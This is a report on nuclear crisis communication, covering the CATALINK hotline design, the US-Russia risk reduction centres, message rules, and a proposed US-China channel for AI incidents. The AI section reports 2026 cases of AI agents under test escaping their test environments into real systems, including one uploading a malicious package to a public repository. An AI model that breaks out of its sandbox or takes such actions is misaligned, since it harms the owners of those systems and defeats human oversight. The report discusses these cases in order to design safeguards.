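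The nodes in a mesh have to keep track of which neighbours still work, and their reports use up capacity. If 1,000 nodes each sent a 20-byte update over a single channel running at 75 bits per second, the updates would take 36 minutes. Guerrero cites American military tests of mesh radios that found poor range, heavy power use and a workload for network managers that might not be practical in the field. A hotline can avoid some of these problems because its messages are few and short. Each node could repeat any message it has not seen before, which wastes capacity but requires no map of the network.

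### One message through CATALINK

CATALINK has three parts. The Puck is a small computer for writing, encrypting and reading messages. The Broker connects the Puck to outside networks and chooses a route for its messages. The Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS) is a mesh network that would run permanently on several frequencies. The 2020 design in *Last Chance* had only the Puck and ROCCS, and IST added the Broker later.

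Suppose the leader of one state wants to offer another a ceasefire. The two governments have already exchanged keys in person. An aide who travels with the leader, like the US officer who carries the nuclear codes, connects a keyboard and screen to the Puck and switches it on. The Puck runs on 12 volts, so a car battery could power it. As it starts, it checks its software piece by piece, beginning with a part that nobody can change.

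The aide types the offer and the Puck encrypts it, so an attacker who took over the Broker or a relay could delay or destroy the message but not read it. The Broker then picks a route based on which ones are available, how dangerous each one is and the kind of message. It might use the commercial internet in peacetime and a satellite, fibre cable or radio in a crisis. For a short and vital message, the Broker should use every working route at once, since the receiving terminal can discard extra copies by their message number.

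If the normal networks have failed, the message enters ROCCS and passes from node to node until it reaches the other side's Broker and Puck. The receiving Puck sends a receipt only after it has decrypted the message. A translator then reads the text and takes it to the leader.

*Last Chance* estimates that all this would take about ten minutes, including a first translation, if the receiving Puck and its operator are ready. That is longer than the seven minutes or so an American president might have to decide under attack. Messages agreed and translated by both sides beforehand would cut the time considerably. The Puck may also be switched off, which could cause a more serious delay. ROCCS is always on, so the Broker should sound an alarm to bring someone to the Puck when a message arrives.

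The receipt shows that a Puck decrypted the text, not that the leader has read it. The receipt can also get lost. The first leader would then not know whether the offer had arrived, and the second would not know whether the first knew that it had. Sending a receipt for the receipt would only create the same uncertainty about the new receipt. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can remove it. A ceasefire offer should therefore not depend on a final confirmation. "We will hold our fire until 18:00" is safer than "we will stop when we know that you have agreed".

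### What the relays would be

ROCCS has to cross oceans, and *Last Chance* favors a mesh of ships and offshore rigs because a network at sea would face the fewest regulatory obstacles and be the most likely to survive an attack. Ground stations are easier to destroy, and aircraft need permission from aviation authorities. Satellites have little room for equipment and power and may cost too much to launch.

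The sea option would need many ships to cover long distances. Because the Earth curves, two ships with antennas 30 metres above the water can reach each other directly only within about 45 kilometres. A chain across 5,500 kilometres of the Atlantic would need around 120 evenly spaced ships, and a mesh would need several times as many. Lower frequencies that follow the sea surface reach further but carry less data. Balloons at an altitude of 20 kilometres could be more than 1,000 kilometres apart, so a handful would be enough. *Last Chance* suggested Google's Loon balloons for this, but the company closed that project in 2021.

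The design keeps ROCCS running at all times instead of launching drones or small satellites in an emergency. A network that nobody uses is unlikely to work in a crisis. Constant encrypted traffic also hides when two leaders start exchanging messages. But somebody has to pay for and repair a worldwide fleet of relays that carries almost no real messages.

Steins (2025), in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*, reports that technical experts at a later workshop, held in Washington in November 2024, recommended studying satellite meshes for use when ground conditions are bad. They named SpaceX's Starlink as an example but did not propose using it. They also recommended getting advice from Russian and Chinese engineers and setting common technical standards, without which equipment from different countries might not connect. An American company's satellites would be a difficult choice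 for Moscow or Beijing, since the United States could order the company to cut off their access.

### Parts that rivals can check

Governments have good reason to fear hidden flaws in foreign cipher machines. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged machines to more than a hundred governments, including India's and Pakistan's. Journalists revealed the full story in 2020. CATALINK's main backers are the Swiss and German foreign ministries, so a sceptical buyer will want more than a promise that the system has no hidden flaws.

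IST proposes making the whole design public. The 2020 design specifies a processor based on RISC-V, an instruction set (the list of basic commands a chip can carry out) that anyone may use without a licence. A state could use an existing open chip design or create its own, then have the chip made in a factory it trusts. The core of the operating system would be seL4, which has a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The start-up program would contain no code that only the manufacturer can read.

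The system uses very little software so that a small team could inspect all of it. Attackers, including those using AI, also have less code to search for flaws. Publishing the design does little to weaken security because the protection comes from the secret keys. IST plans to invite teams from around the world to try to break in before any state relies on the system.

An open design does not prove that a finished chip matches it. A factory could add a few circuits that aren't in the design, and finding them among millions of others is slow and uncertain. The United States and China can make a simple processor domestically, but Pakistan and North Korea would find it much harder. *Last Chance* proposes a neutral factory that every government could audit, though that would bring back some of the dependence the design is meant to avoid. It also mentions programmable chips, whose circuits the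 owner sets up after buying the chip. A saboteur at the factory would not know in advance which part of the chip will handle the keys.

The proof for seL4 also has limits. It covers the core of the operating system but not the messaging program that runs on it, and it assumes that the processor works correctly. It would not stop an operator from photographing the screen with a phone.

ROCCS has a different supply problem because its members would own it jointly. No government could build all the relays itself, and a relay under hostile control could block messages. Members should therefore spread their nodes among the others' so that no single state's equipment forms a bottleneck.

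### The project in 2026

CATALINK remains a design, which the Institute for Security and Technology called "a blueprint" in March 2026. The public prototype is a set of programs and protocol papers by n2vi that covers the Puck and its connection to ROCCS. It has exchanged a few messages but, according to its description, is "still a long way from a product ready for real-world use". The prototype shows that the messaging program can be small, but not that a worldwide mesh would survive jamming or a nuclear explosion.

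The early timetable was much faster. *Last Chance* estimated that a first Puck prototype would take twelve months and cost $10–12 million. ROCCS was to cost another $18–22 million over two years, with tests on fewer than 10 nodes, then 100, then 1,000, and a launch with nine to fourteen states. Five years later, in May 2025, Steins still listed the network's design among the work to come. The budgets left out the cost of running the finished network, which the project planned to estimate towards the end.

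Research funding for the idea has been steadier. *The German Federal Foreign Office Commits Support*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), announced a German grant in July 2022. In January 2025, IST announced that Germany and Switzerland would support the project through 2027. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so neither could be one of the hotline's main users.

In October 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology launched a working group on the political obstacles. *IST Launches New Crisis Communications Resilience Working Group* (2023) says the members would suggest ways to get the nine nuclear-armed states to cooperate and develop rules for using CATALINK. The 24 members and two chairs included researchers at institutes in Russia, India and Pakistan, but none at an institute in China. The announcement conceded that there had been no "significant progress" on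 crisis communications. In December 2025, the project released a three-minute animated film narrated by Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO.

The Institute for Security and Technology names no nuclear-armed state that has adopted CATALINK or formally evaluated it. It has briefed governments with and without nuclear weapons, but the briefings don't commit them to anything. Its paper *The CATALINK Brief* describes what will happen "once states express interest" and says a global hotline would need the support of most nuclear-armed states.

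### Whether anyone would join

The most obvious objection to CATALINK is that it lacks committed users. A communication network is of little use to the first state that joins, so each state has a reason to wait for the others. IST replies that the system would be of some use even if only some nuclear-armed states took part. That is true for a pair such as India and Pakistan, whose existing lines have a poor record, but two neighbours do not need a fleet of relays across the world's oceans.

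It makes sense for two governments to build and test Pucks first, over circuits they already have and at a fraction of the cost, and to decide about ROCCS later. If they refused to take that first step, a tougher network would be unlikely to change their minds. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, made a similar point at IST's Geneva workshop, saying that even the most resilient military link will fail if one side hesitates to respond.

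Willing governments can set up a hotline quickly with ordinary equipment. South Korea, Japan and the United States opened a three-way line between their national security advisers in October 2023, about three months after announcing it. This supports the view that missing hotlines are missing for political reasons. But the three governments were on friendly terms and did not design the line to outlast a nuclear war, so it provides little evidence about whether an existing hotline would survive an attack.

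### A new target

Every added system gives attackers another target. Jamming ROCCS, or planting false faults in it, might alarm a government that had come to rely on it. IST replies that CATALINK would supplement the existing hotlines, so losing it would leave a government no worse off than before. This is true only if governments keep paying for the old lines and the two systems use separate cables and ground stations.

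The danger would be greater if governments also used ROCCS to command their own forces. A nuclear launch order is a short coded text, so a network that can carry 500 characters through a nuclear war would be well suited to sending one. An enemy that suspected such use would have a strong military reason to destroy ROCCS. *Last Chance* encouraged that suspicion by suggesting that CATALINK might later become part of national nuclear command systems. IST now says that CATALINK should run parallel to those systems and stay separate from them.

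An enemy may not believe a state's promise to keep its own military communications off the hotline, because the messages are encrypted and the enemy can't check. ROCCS could enforce part of the promise by accepting only registered Pucks and refusing to carry messages between two terminals of the same state. Relays would then need to see which states each message comes from and goes to, which would reduce privacy. That would be a reasonable trade, since a hotline that looks like a military network is unlikely to last long in a war.

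### Whether a state at war wants its enemy able to talk

Armed forces plan to cut an enemy's communications. The strategist Paul Bracken, quoted in *Last Chance*, warns that such plans don't account for how the attacks would affect escalation. A commander might think the hotline helps the enemy, who could use it to stall for time or to send threats, as Kosygin did in 1967.

A government that wants anything less than the other side's complete destruction benefits from the enemy's ability to communicate, because it needs someone there who can accept terms. If it kills the enemy's leader or cuts every link, submarine captains and missile crews may have nobody to tell them to stop. When Carter wrote about the problem, ending a nuclear war before it became an all-out exchange was a stated goal of American strategy.

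A ceasefire requires more than a hotline, because a leader who can reach the enemy but not their own forces could agree to one and be unable to carry it out. Carter expected communication within each military to be difficult in a nuclear war, and communication between the two sides to be even harder. An attacker who hoped to negotiate would have to spare some of the enemy's command network as well as the hotline, which few military planners would want to do.

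Leaders may also be afraid to use the line because a radio signal can help an enemy locate the transmitter. In a war, the leader beside it may be the most valuable target in the country. Narrow satellite beams reduce the risk. Placing the Broker and its antennas tens of kilometres from the leader, and connecting them to the Puck by buried fibre, is safer still, with a second site in case the first is lost.

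Two governments could also agree in peacetime not to attack a few named hotline stations. The stations would have to be well away from command bunkers and missile bases, because otherwise the promise would protect those too and the other side would not keep it. Nobody could enforce the agreement once a war had begun, but military planners would still know which sites to leave off their target lists. An agreement also costs much less than trying to build stations that can survive a direct hit.

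## Staffing the line and agreeing rules for its use

Even an undamaged hotline is useless unless someone at the other end is awake, can read the message and has permission to answer it. No rule can force leaders to reply if they have decided not to, as China's leaders apparently had when American calls went unanswered. But staffing and standing orders determine what happens when leaders haven't decided whether to reply. If every reply needs a leader's approval, messages go unanswered whenever that leader is asleep or undecided. Letting a duty officer answer routine questions without approval means those questions go unanswered only if someone senior decides they should.

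The American and Russian risk reduction centres operate under standing orders. They kept exchanging messages after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut most other contacts between the two governments.

### How the risk reduction centres work

In 1983 a working group under two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and also discuss each side's doctrine and forces. The agreement that the two governments signed on 15 September 1987 was much narrower. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the Soviet negotiators insisted on confining the centres to nuclear matters. An office in the State Department and another in the Soviet defence ministry would exchange the notices that other treaties required. Under a protocol to the agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists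 reproduces, the two sides had to agree on the scope and format of these notices and keep them confidential. Either side could also send other messages "as a display of good will".

According to the US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the American centre runs three eight-hour shifts a day and must always have an officer qualified in Russian on duty. In 2023 TIME reported that a handful of officers worked in a windowless room on the department's fifth floor. The centre had two back-up sites and was connected to Russia by satellite and undersea cable. A test message arrived from Moscow every two hours, in a mix of Russian and uneven English.

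Most notices start in another agency, such as the Pentagon. A watch officer checks the draft against the format for that type of notice, colleagues review it, and the centre sends it in English within the time the treaty allows. The Russians translate it themselves. When a Russian notice arrives, the American officer translates it and sends it to the relevant agencies. If it is urgent, the officer first telephones the military and intelligence agencies on a secure line.

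Fixed formats make these messages quick to send. A launch notice under a 1988 agreement, for example, must give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The drafter fills in the blanks, and a computer can translate some notices automatically. Gottemoeller and Zhukov stress that such messages are in effect authorised in advance, so no senior official has to make a phone call each time.

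The centre also handles notices from dozens of other countries. These five agreements accounted for nearly all its traffic in 2022:

| Agreement | Notices received | Notices sent |
|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian long-range nuclear forces) | 891 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,561 | 36 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 77 | 122 |
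| Hague Code of Conduct (missile and space launches) | 66 | 114 |

New START thus produced about two in five of all the notices, and almost four in five of those that Washington sent.

### What remains after New START

Most of that exchange with Russia stopped three years before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June. American officials told TIME that Russia's total would probably fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. Sokov (2026) argues in *End of New START* that the serious damage happened then, and that the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 made it permanent. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that later that month Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, denied that the two governments had informally agreed to keep observing the treaty's limits.

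The launch notices continue because they come under the 1988 agreement. In August 2026 the Russian state broadcaster RT reported the foreign ministry as saying that Russia and the United States still notify each other of launches. The ministry was dismissing an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, saying the appeal was meant for states without such arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Russian officials have also restated their commitment to nuclear crisis communication.

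Efforts to extend the system have made no progress so far. The United States proposed launch notices and a crisis communication arrangement among the five permanent members of the Security Council, but said in May 2026 that the five had not agreed. On 6 July China tested a submarine-launched missile and reportedly gave Washington little warning.

The Washington–Moscow channel still has staff at both ends and messages to carry, but the two militaries now know less about each other. When Russia moves a missile out of its base for repairs, the Americans may see the move by satellite, but Russia does not notify them of the reason.

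It is hard to show how much the centres reduce the risk of war. After the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow on 11 September 2001, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell the Russians that American forces had gone to DEFCON 3 because of the emergency, and that the move was not aimed at them. But nobody has shown that Moscow would have reacted dangerously without the message.

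Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Norway notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. They think the Russian centre, which sits inside the defence ministry, would have delivered it. That is plausible, though the notice would still have had to get from the centre to the radar crews. Gottemoeller was the under secretary of state for arms control, so she is assessing a system she once helped to oversee.

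### Answering at all hours

Steins wants a neutral, multilateral group to draft voluntary rules for hotlines, beginning with a promise to answer day and night. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, or five or six with leave and training.

Languages add to the cost. *H.R. 8086* (2026), which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in March, would write the American centre into law. The bill would require at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Russian and Mandarin and understands arms control. Few people have all these skills, and putting two linguists on every shift would require ten or twelve of them. The centre has experimented with machine translation for languages it cannot staff around the clock.

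A government can obey this rule and still stall. In December 1971, for example, Moscow answered only that it was clarifying the circumstances. Two deadlines would help. An operator might have two minutes to acknowledge a message, and the government might have fifteen to reply, even if only to say when a full answer will come. A hostile government might also overload the other side's desk with trivial questions, so it makes sense to let the desk set routine messages aside in a crisis.

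A government can also break the rule to show displeasure, and the more reliably it usually answers, the more alarm its silence will cause. North Korea has periodically stopped answering South Korean calls in tense periods, including from February 2016 to January 2018, according to the Arms Control Association.

Officials sometimes neglect a hotline because another channel is easier to use. Walker and Wehsener note that President Macron has used WhatsApp with foreign counterparts. He had to change phones over fears that the spyware Pegasus had compromised his messages. If leaders mostly talk on an app, the hotline's operators get less practice and may not know what the leaders have already said.

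### Deputies and drills

At the Institute for Security and Technology's Geneva workshop, David Helvey said that hotlines depend heavily on leaders delegating authority in advance. Without authorised spokespeople, an officer who answers may be afraid to say anything.

Walker and Wehsener say each government should settle beforehand whether an incident calls for a message, who decides to send it, who writes it and who transmits it. In one sensible division of authority, duty officers could confirm facts, a military chief could halt a local operation, and only the head of government could make nuclear threats or concessions. Each post would have named deputies in a fixed order.

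A leader who delegates gives up some control. This may suit Beijing least, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a Chinese government unused to routine communications without constant supervision from above. But Russia already uses its centre to exchange notices with China under border agreements from 1996 and 1997, so the obstacle may have more to do with Washington than with routine messages.

A government could abuse the arrangement by putting forward a deputy with no power to decide anything, or by saying afterwards that the deputy had exceeded instructions. The two sides can limit this by listing in writing which commitments each office may make. The list should name only offices. The names of the people who hold them should be kept on a separate, secret page, because an impostor or a military planner could use them.

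A hotline drill should run all the way from the terminal to the leader or a deputy, and organisers should sometimes act as if the first person on the list cannot be found. The tests every two hours show that the operators are awake and the equipment runs, but not that a message would reach a president. On 11 September 2001 NORAD asked three times for someone from the civil aviation authority to join an emergency conference. The official who joined about fifteen minutes later knew nothing about emergency procedures. China and South Korea have had lines between their navies and air forces since 2008 but, according to the Arms Control Association's 2020 account, had never tested them in a simulated crisis.

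Hotline drills take up leaders' time, and joint drills show an adversary how quickly the other government reacts and which officials are involved. A state could also use a drill as cover for a real attack, or send so many drill messages that its opponent stops taking the line seriously. Each government can rehearse its internal steps privately and use joint drills only to practice exchanging messages. Drill messages need a format that nobody could mistake for a real warning; NORAD changed its line checks after 1980 to prevent the same confusion.

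### What to say on the line

Steins also suggests short codes with agreed meanings, such as "No launch detected". Codes save time on drafting and translation, but their meanings have to be defined carefully. "No launch detected" could mean that the sender has launched nothing, or only that the sender's satellites have seen nothing. In a false alarm like that of September 1983, the Soviet Union would have wanted to know whether the United States had launched anything, and a careless American officer might have sent the code to report only what the satellites had seen.

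These are possible texts, with what the two sides would have to settle about each:

| Text | To settle in advance | What the recipient could check |
|---|---|---|
| "We have launched no missiles" | Whether tests and space rockets count | Its own satellites and radars |
| "We have detected no launch" | Which regions the sender's sensors cover | Its own satellites and radars |
| "We launched one missile by accident" | How to give the launch site and target | The missile's track |
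| "We have raised our alert because of …" | Which forces the alert covers | Whether those forces move |
| "The statement at … was not ours" | Which offices the sender must ask first | Very little |

Negotiating a list like this could take months, and it may still omit the event that matters. An officer in a hurry might then choose the closest text on the list, even though it is wrong, so the line must always accept free text as well. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a special crisis notice that the receiving centre's system would flag at once, prompting urgent calls within that government. Officials would stop treating the flag as urgent if either side used it for ordinary complaints. None of these texts would make it harder for a government to lie.

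A ban on threats is harder to write. Kosygin's 1967 ultimatum was a threat, but Johnson also learned from it where the Soviet Union would stop tolerating the Israeli advance. If the rules had banned threats from the hotline, Kosygin might have delivered the ultimatum in public, where backing down is harder. A government could also call any unwelcome warning a threat and use that as an excuse to hang up.

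The ban makes more sense for duty offices and deconfliction lines, which are valuable because their messages are dull and factual. A better rule for leaders' lines would require any warning to name the act that would trigger a response and to leave time to avoid it. Some leaders would refuse because they would lose the advantage of vagueness, and a leader could still issue an ultimatum with an impossible deadline.

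### Disowning a fake

In 2008 Pakistan needed a third government and most of a day to learn that India's foreign minister had not threatened its president. Two governments could agree on a faster procedure:

1. The government that receives a suspicious call, video or message sends its time, channel and main claim over the hotline.
2. The other side's duty officer acknowledges the query and asks a fixed list of offices, including the leader's.
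3. Within a set time, the officer replies "ours", "not ours" or "still checking".
4. Until then, the first government treats the item as unconfirmed and does not move forces because of it alone.
5. Both keep a numbered record, and either may publish the denial.

The rules must allow a third reply besides yes and no, because no duty officer knows everything that every ministry has said. An officer limited to yes or no might disown a genuine statement. Proof of who sent the reply helps, but it cannot show that the officer asked the right people.

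Each query reveals to the other side what the sender is watching and what worries it. A government could exploit the procedure by releasing a threat through an obscure account, watching the reaction and then disowning it. It could also deny a genuine recording that had become embarrassing, or answer "still checking" for hours while its forces moved. The numbered record makes repeated tricks easier to spot, but does not prevent the first one. Fakers could also overload the line by producing more videos than officials can ask about, so the procedure should cover only items that would otherwise change a military decision.

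### Why a denial persuades so little

Suppose a government sees worrying movements across the border and puts the chance that its neighbour is planning a deliberate attack at 30%. It asks over the hotline, and the neighbour denies it. The government would expect a denial from 95% of innocent neighbours and 60% of guilty ones, since some attackers would stay silent or make demands. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

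In 1,000 hypothetical crises that look like this from the outside, the neighbour is planning an attack in 300 and denies it in 180 of those. In the other 700 it is innocent, and it says so in 665. Of the 845 denials, 180 are lies, so a denial lowers the estimated chance that the neighbour is planning an attack only from 30% to about 21%.

Now suppose the government asks for an act it can check, such as returning bombers to their home base. Perhaps 80% of innocent neighbours would comply but only 10% of guilty ones, because an attacker needs the bombers where they are. The neighbour then complies in 560 of the innocent cases and 30 of the guilty ones, so the estimated chance of guilt falls to 30 in 590, or about 5%.

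The same assumptions give these results for other starting estimates:

| Chance of attack at the start | After a denial | After no denial | After the act | After no act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 47% | 1% | 33% |
| 30% | 21% | 77% | 5% | 66% |
| 70% | 60% | 95% | 23% | 91% |

An innocent government gains little by answering but loses a great deal by staying silent. If the line always worked, silence would raise a 30% suspicion of guilt to 77%. If the line failed half the time, regardless of guilt, silence would raise the suspicion only to 36%. Regular tests therefore make silence easier to interpret, but they also make a sudden fault more dangerous, because it looks like a refusal to answer.

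Repeating the denial would barely help, since a government that has lied once will usually lie again. One innocent government in five would not perform the act, perhaps because it feared an attack itself, and suspicion of it would then rise to 66%. Offering a choice of several acts is safer than demanding a particular one.

Real leaders do not reason with percentages and may disagree about every input. But the conclusion depends mainly on how much more likely an innocent government is than a guilty one to take the action the other side sees. In this example, an innocent government is eight times as likely as a guilty one to recall its bombers, but only about 1.6 times as likely to issue a denial.

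### Tying messages to visible acts

Steins recommends linking hotline messages to actions that the other side can verify and that would put an attacker at a disadvantage. If half of the guilty governments in the example also recalled their bombers as a trick, the estimate would fall only to 21%, the same as after a denial.

A conciliatory gesture is strong evidence of peaceful intent only if a government planning an attack would be unlikely to make it. When Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" in February 2022, the United States postponed a missile test and left its own nuclear alert level unchanged. Moscow could see that no test took place, which removed one event it might have misread. But a government planning an attack could also have postponed a test, so the delay was weak evidence of peaceful intent. Keeping mobile launchers in their garrisons would be stronger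 evidence, because launchers in known places are easier to destroy. For the same reason, a frightened government that is not planning an attack may refuse to do it. Small steps that both sides take at the same time carry less risk for each.

The recipient must also be able to see the act. Washington could watch bombers return to a Russian base, but North Korea has few means of watching an American base. Governments without good satellites would need acts that show up on radar or in commercial satellite pictures, or reports from an observer they trust. This approach suits the hours and days before a missile launch, when forces are moving and each side is guessing why, but it can't help much in the minutes after one.

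Sokov proposes that a state notify its adversary when it gathers long-range conventional weapons, because the adversary might mistake this for preparation for a first strike. The notice could list the units, their location and the date they will leave. It would expose some military plans, and a state could use it to disguise a real build-up as an exercise. But if the units were still there after that date, the other side would know something was wrong.

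In May 2025, Indian and Pakistani officers agreed on a specific hour for a ceasefire to begin, so each army could tell whether the other was still firing after that time. Each accused the other of violations within hours, but the fighting died down.

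## A separate channel for AI incidents

An AI incident channel is a link between governments for warning of serious events caused by AI systems. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. It would be separate from a nuclear hotline, but their uses could overlap. If an AI system that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might suspect an attack, and Washington would have to decide quickly which line to use and how much to admit.

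### How the idea reached the two governments

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security between outside experts, whose work helps inform official talks. The governments have met less often. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, there had been none for two years. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the expert dialogue.

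Two of the dialogue's participants published proposals in early September, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang also wanted a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems, protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, the two countries could use the phrase to justify very different systems.

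Melanie Sisson's rule would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This would make accidental attacks rarer but harder to explain as accidents. If both governments had promised that a human starts every such attack, the victim of a runaway system would have more reason to think that somebody ordered it. A government that adopts Sisson's rule therefore has more need of a line like Jiang's.

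*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a broader arrangement, with an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time. It also recommends that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" from AI, as opposed to ordinary commercial competition. That distinction came from a post by China's state broadcaster that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks.

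American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before the September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and named runaway AI agents among the main risks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as running programs or visiting websites.

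### The American and Chinese texts

The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, Washington time, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Chinese government published its list of results the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both documents.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
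| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They agree on "the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to the White House, both sides agreed to use it, but the Chinese list uses the ordinary term, as did the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun two days later. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. Under that reading, the American text would leave out nearly every system that could cause an incident today, including a faulty missile-tracking program. The two governments could settle this by stating in the channel's rules that the terms mean the same thing.

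Each of the two texts describes the channel in a single sentence that names no office, deadline or kind of event. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. The 1963 hotline agreement was also short, but its annex specified the circuits, teleprinters and encryption keys.

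The two governments also want different things from the wider talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo said China was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue but wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules for AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. A channel that only passes on facts about incidents fits both positions, which may be why the two governments could agree on it.

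### Whether the channel exists yet

On 10 November Bessent described the plan in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which he still described as a plan more than six weeks after the summit.

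Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence and agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, without saying what these were. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

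AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this promise from the same interview. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human. An automated response to a hacker would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Jiang had asked for a shared definition to prevent this kind of ambiguity. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the pledge would work.

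In early December there was still no confirmation that the dialogue had held its promised November session or that either government had opened its end of the channel. The presidents' conversation may have replaced the session, or officials may have met without announcing it. Crisis planners should treat the channel as agreed but not available. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

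### What counts as an incident

Karson and Koh, whose proposal came out between the May and September summits, offer the most precise definition of an AI incident. They define it as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, and clearly hostile acts by a state.

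The definition can be tried out on incidents from 2026, when several AI models under test broke into real computer systems. In July an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Xiao writes that an open-source model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped contain it. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between July and September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. By Anthropic's account, the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real but did not try to hide what they did. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

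Xiao lists events that the two governments should have a way to discuss, but does not define an incident. The events are major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities. The table applies both approaches to two real cases and three imaginary ones, and the answers in it are judgements.

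| Event | Karson and Koh's definition | Xiao's list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Hugging Face | Probably not, because it ended without a large-scale response | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Only if the package spread widely | Yes |
| A similar agent enters a Chinese power company | Yes, if it threatened the electricity supply | Yes |
| Criminals steal an advanced model | Unclear, because nobody may be in danger yet | Unclear |
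| A model's answers slowly get worse | No | No |

Under Karson and Koh's threshold, the channel would probably have gone unused during the most instructive AI accidents of the year. It is unclear whether the threshold covers stolen models, although Karson and Koh name the theft and uncontrolled spread of a model as one reason to have the channel. Xiao's list is too broad. Advanced models behave unexpectedly all the time, and staff who received a report of every example would soon stop reading them.

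The rule excluding hostile acts by a state is hard to apply because, when an intrusion begins, the victim usually does not know whether a government ordered it. That uncertainty is the reason for having the channel. The rule works only if both sides use the channel until they know whether a government was responsible, then move the dispute elsewhere.

One solution is to have two kinds of message. A country would have to send an alert when an AI system may have entered computers in the other country, when it is spreading and nobody can stop it, or when the other country could mistake its actions for a state attack. Other incidents of interest would go into a routine notice within, say, two weeks. Under this rule, the malicious package would have required an alert, since anyone in China could have downloaded it until the repository removed it. The Hugging Face break-in would have required an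 alert only if the agent had reached Chinese users' data or was still spreading; otherwise, a notice would have been enough.

### Who would answer

Karson and Koh want civilians at both ends, because they expect political quarrels to disrupt military contacts first. For the American end, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the nuclear risk reduction centre. Technical help would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests new models by agreement with the leading companies. The head of the desk could come from the State Department and the deputy from CAISI.

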